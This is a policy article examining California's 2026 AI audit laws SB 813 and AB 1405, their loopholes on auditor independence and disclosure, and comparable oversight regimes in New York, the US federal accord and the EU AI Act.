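California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as a way to stop AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. Despite that headline, SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

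SB 813 instead requires a state agency to decide by 2028 which auditors qualify as "independent verification organisations". The company being assessed may pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The company can still hire a different organisation the next year, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

Each verifier must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the report does not have to include its findings about individual developers. If someone sues a developer for harm, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. Under an early version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the court in a lawsuit over injury or damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved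 otherwise. Developers would then have had a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

Such legal protection is one way a scheme could go wrong. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It could also overlook the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. The paper gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

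AB 1405 regulates the auditors who check compliance with California law. From 2029 they must register with the state, keep their evidence for ten years and disclose in each report what they could not examine. But the report goes to the company they audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration if they don't correct the problem when given the chance, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

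The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes an earlier version that barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so someone could finish a favourable audit and apply to the developer days later. The law is stricter about people who leave a company to become auditors. Those who had significant responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before they can audit it.

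After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered the state to move faster. The criteria for verifiers are now due by 1 May 2027 and the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked experts whether leading developers should have to let verifiers work inside their laboratories, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports.

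They answered in November with a state report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommends compulsory testing by outsiders at every stage of training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set the basic standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests and send regulators their unredacted findings. Given strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe, officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order in court (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

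This would give California something close to a bank supervisor's access and powers. Developers would also have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. The report's proposals on money are more cautious. It suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies, which would copy part of the Gujarat scheme. It also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to a public computing service, not a central pool to pay for audits. None of these proposals is binding, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

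Illinois (SB 315) and New York have laws similar to SB 53, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee them. The department also supervises banks, so its staff have long experience of checking firms that know more than their supervisor does.

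President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The EU's oversight of AI developers comes closest to bank supervision. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

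Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to have independent evaluators test such models. Developers choose the evaluators, and can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. As long as so few organisations can do this work, developers may be able to use the second exception fairly often.
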